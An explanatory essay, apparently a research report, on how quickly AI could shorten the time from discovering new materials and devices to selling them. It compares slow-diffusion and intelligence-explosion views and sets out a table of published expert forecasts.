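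Regulators can move quickly when they have a reason to. In 2020 Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, while most earlier vaccines had taken years. Companies overlapped the stages of their trials, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. But researchers still had to wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer's main trial needed about 170 infections among some 43,000 volunteers, which took only months because the virus was spreading so fast. Decades of earlier work on this type of vaccine also helped, as did a level of money and attention that a better coating for turbine blades won't get.

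Demand is the hardest to classify, because AI also creates it. Companies that build data centres will pay well for faster chips, cooler memory and more electricity, and they replace their equipment often. New materials and circuits for data centres may therefore reach the market sooner than equally good ones for bridges or power cables, and the difference would have little to do with how well AI designs them.

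### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. They distinguish between progress in AI models, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. A sudden improvement in the models doesn't make a hospital or factory reorganise any faster, so they expect the largest effects to take decades.

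Narayanan and Kapoor put electricity and the internet in the same category, so "normal" does not mean minor here. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it doesn't mean predictable either. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their main claim as the models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to matter more than progress in AI's abilities.

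Their best recent evidence comes from software. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan wrote that many companies now use AI to write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, and that it isn't clear users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the work between well-defined tasks, such as deciding what to build, and that work to limit the overall speed.

This is strong evidence about delays in physical products, because software companies don't have to wait for furnaces or factories. If organisations slow down even software, they will probably slow down new materials too. But the evidence is recent. Few companies had reached this stage a year earlier, and some may be in the dip of the productivity J-curve, when reorganisation costs more than it returns.

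Much of the argument also concerns the diffusion lag, the time from first product to wide use. The argument could still hold if a company put an AI-designed circuit in next year's processor, and adoption lags were already shortening before generative AI arrived. "Decades" is therefore a poor estimate of how long it takes to first sell something that fits into an existing product.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that the "normal technology" view holds unless something breaks the trend, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Even then, Narayanan doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

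### Could a century of progress fit into a decade?

In 2024, Acemoglu forecast that AI would have a small economic effect. He left out changes to science because large advances of that sort seemed unlikely to him within ten years. Others had expected AI to transform research much sooner. Within about two years of his forecast, AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argued that much of the progress in biology comes from a few broadly useful methods, such as gene sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which a small number of talented people invented. Millions of capable AI systems doing research might invent many more. He accepted that experiments, physical limits and human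 institutions would slow progress, but expected AI to find ways around some of these over time.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought estimated that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, as companies add chips and make models more efficient. Once AI does as much research as people do, total effort will grow at close to AI's rate. They argued that this could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, even if new ideas get steadily harder to find. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, links this view to two others, that self-improving AI is imminent and that superintelligence is imminent, and distinguishes the direction of change each view predicts from the speed it predicts.

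Fitting a century of progress into a decade means an average speed-up of ten. The whole project for the 20-year material would have to take two years. If discovery takes 0.2 years, scale-up and qualification must also become ten times faster, falling from 18 years to 1.8. More research can't achieve that unless it changes how people build factories and test materials.

The claim could still be true of discoveries even if it is false of products. Suppose discoveries become ten times as frequent next year, but each still takes 18 years to reach customers. Customers would notice no change for those 18 years. After that, new materials would arrive ten times as often, provided that laboratories and factories had grown enough to handle them.

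Kapoor and colleagues reject compressed-century predictions as technological determinism because, in their view, such predictions assume that a superintelligence would remove every obstacle between an invention and its effects. Amodei is more careful than that. He lists the obstacles and asks how far intelligence can reduce each one, but he gives little evidence on how long AI would need to get around a shortage of factories or a regulator who wants five years of data.

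### Robots and ordinary jobs

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, addressed the shortage of factories directly in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They described three stages. First, AI directs human workers, who produce more because they always have expert advice. Robots then replace the workers and build factories that make more robots. Finally, much smaller machines, perhaps on the scale of molecules, copy themselves even faster.

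The speed depends on the doubling time, which is how long the robots and factories need to make as many again. If it is one year, capacity grows tenfold in

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years.

The world is far from that now. Factories have about 5 million robots and install about 600,000 a year, or 12% of the current stock. At that growth rate, the stock would take about six years to double and 20 to grow tenfold, even if no robots wore out. Today's robots also don't build factories. Every other input has to keep up too, so a shortage of copper, electrical transformers or building permits could hold back an otherwise automatic system. Davidson and Hadshar show that factory capacity isn't a permanent limit, but they assume AI and robots that can do nearly all physical work, which nobody has yet.

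Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary jobs rather than research. They noted that research and development accounts for only a modest part of measured growth, while much of the rest comes from giving each worker more equipment. They also argued that AI that could automate all research would need so many practical skills that it could already do much of the other work in the economy.

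On an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil said he thought AI would take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15 years.

Their emphasis on ordinary jobs has some historical support. In a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, transcribed in Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, one of them argued that farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at about the same time during the Industrial Revolution, and that each change made the others more useful. In this view, the Industrial Revolution was not mainly an increase in horsepower.

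The wait for a new material may depend less on research than on ordinary jobs such as running pilot plants, inspecting samples, preparing applications to regulators and training customers. If AI made all of this work twice as fast, the 20-year material would take 11 years, whereas AI that only made discoveries could not get it below 18.

### Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that AI models would be slow to take over ordinary jobs because they can't learn on the job as people do. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

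The main reason to think the old lags may not hold is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI does well, because developers can define a problem narrowly, try many ideas and measure which ones work. They only need a model that performs better, not a new theory.

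Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. The evaluator METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its heavy use of AI probably caused most of the increase.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a million-dollar problem without being able to do either. That is a good reply for AI research and circuit design, where engineers have plenty of well-defined problems and can score the answers. It is weaker for materials, which researchers have to make in a furnace before they can score them.

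Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. But Patel argues that AI research can speed up anyway, and that better AI will then overcome such weaknesses. If so, AI would affect physical products first through more and better designs, and later perhaps through systems that could improve factories and tests too.

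On November 27, Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

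The main question is whether AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. In a software-only explosion, better AI uses the same chips more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident that this would happen, since the process might stop early. Kokotajlo gives slightly better than even odds that companies will fully automate AI research in about 2027, and thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

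Erdil's own timeline also appears to have shortened. In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that human-level AI was about 30 years away. In November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, about 14 years away. The two forecasts may not refer to exactly the same thing.

The record of AI products so far is consistent with both sides of the dispute. Weather services and chip makers adopted some of AI's results quickly, but good replacements for existing parts were often adopted quickly before AI too. Better evidence that AI shortens the old lags would be several AI-designed products that reached customers in well under ten years despite needing new factories and long qualification. No such product has had time to reach customers yet, so their absence supports neither side.

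### What published forecasts ask

There appears to be no published forecast of when an AI-designed material or device will go on sale. The closest forecasts are about discoveries, research projects and AI's general abilities.

| Forecaster | Published | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 academics surveyed by OpenAI | November 2026 | If an important discovery in your field would take 10 years without AI, how much sooner will AI bring it? | At least 3 years sooner: 72%; 7 to 10 years sooner: 21.6% |
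| 528 researchers surveyed by Anthropic | November 2026 | When will AI be able to carry out entire research projects independently? | By 2030: about 40%; by 2035: about 64%; never: 16% |
| Patel | November 13, 2026 | When will AI be at least as good as the best human experts in every field? | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November 27, 2026 | Will an intelligence explosion produce AI better than any human expert before 2029? | More than 50% likely |
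| Erdil | November 27, 2026 | The same question | About 20% likely |
| Erdil | November 27, 2026 | When will full automation arrive? | Median 2040 |
| Erdil | November 27, 2026 | What will AI-controlled robots be able to do in 2027? | Simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed |

OpenAI's question is the most useful for products because it gives a starting point of ten years. The median answer must lie between three and seven years sooner, so the typical respondent expects the discovery after three to seven years instead of ten, a speed-up of 1.4 to 3.3 times. This speed-up applies only to the discovery, not to the market lag that follows. If a product would have needed ten years of discovery and ten more to reach the market, a discovery five years sooner would cut the total from 20 years to 15.

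*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study run for OpenAI, surveyed scientists about AI. The respondents aren't typical scientists, since they had applied for extra access to ChatGPT and then chosen to answer the survey. They estimated that their current work would take 1.9 times as long without AI, but nobody measured this. The paper warns that speeding up only some research tasks may have little effect on progress if other essential tasks remain slow.

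Anthropic's respondents were mostly life and health scientists who already knew AI well. Their answers are hard to interpret for laboratory work, because an "entire research project" might or might not include someone to handle the samples. A biologist who expects AI to plan the experiments and write the paper could answer "by 2030", while a colleague thinking of the bench work could answer "never".

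For physical products, the most direct estimate is still the one Scott and colleagues prepared for NIST in 2018. They estimated that better data, models and production facilities could cut a new material's average time to market by about 35%. Governments and companies would have to pay for those improvements, and Scott and colleagues weren't forecasting the effect of today's AI.

Erdil's robot forecast is modest, but people will be able to check it by the end of 2027. A robot that folds laundry at human speed must handle soft objects that lie differently each time. A robot with that skill could probably take over some of the sample handling that laboratories still do by hand.
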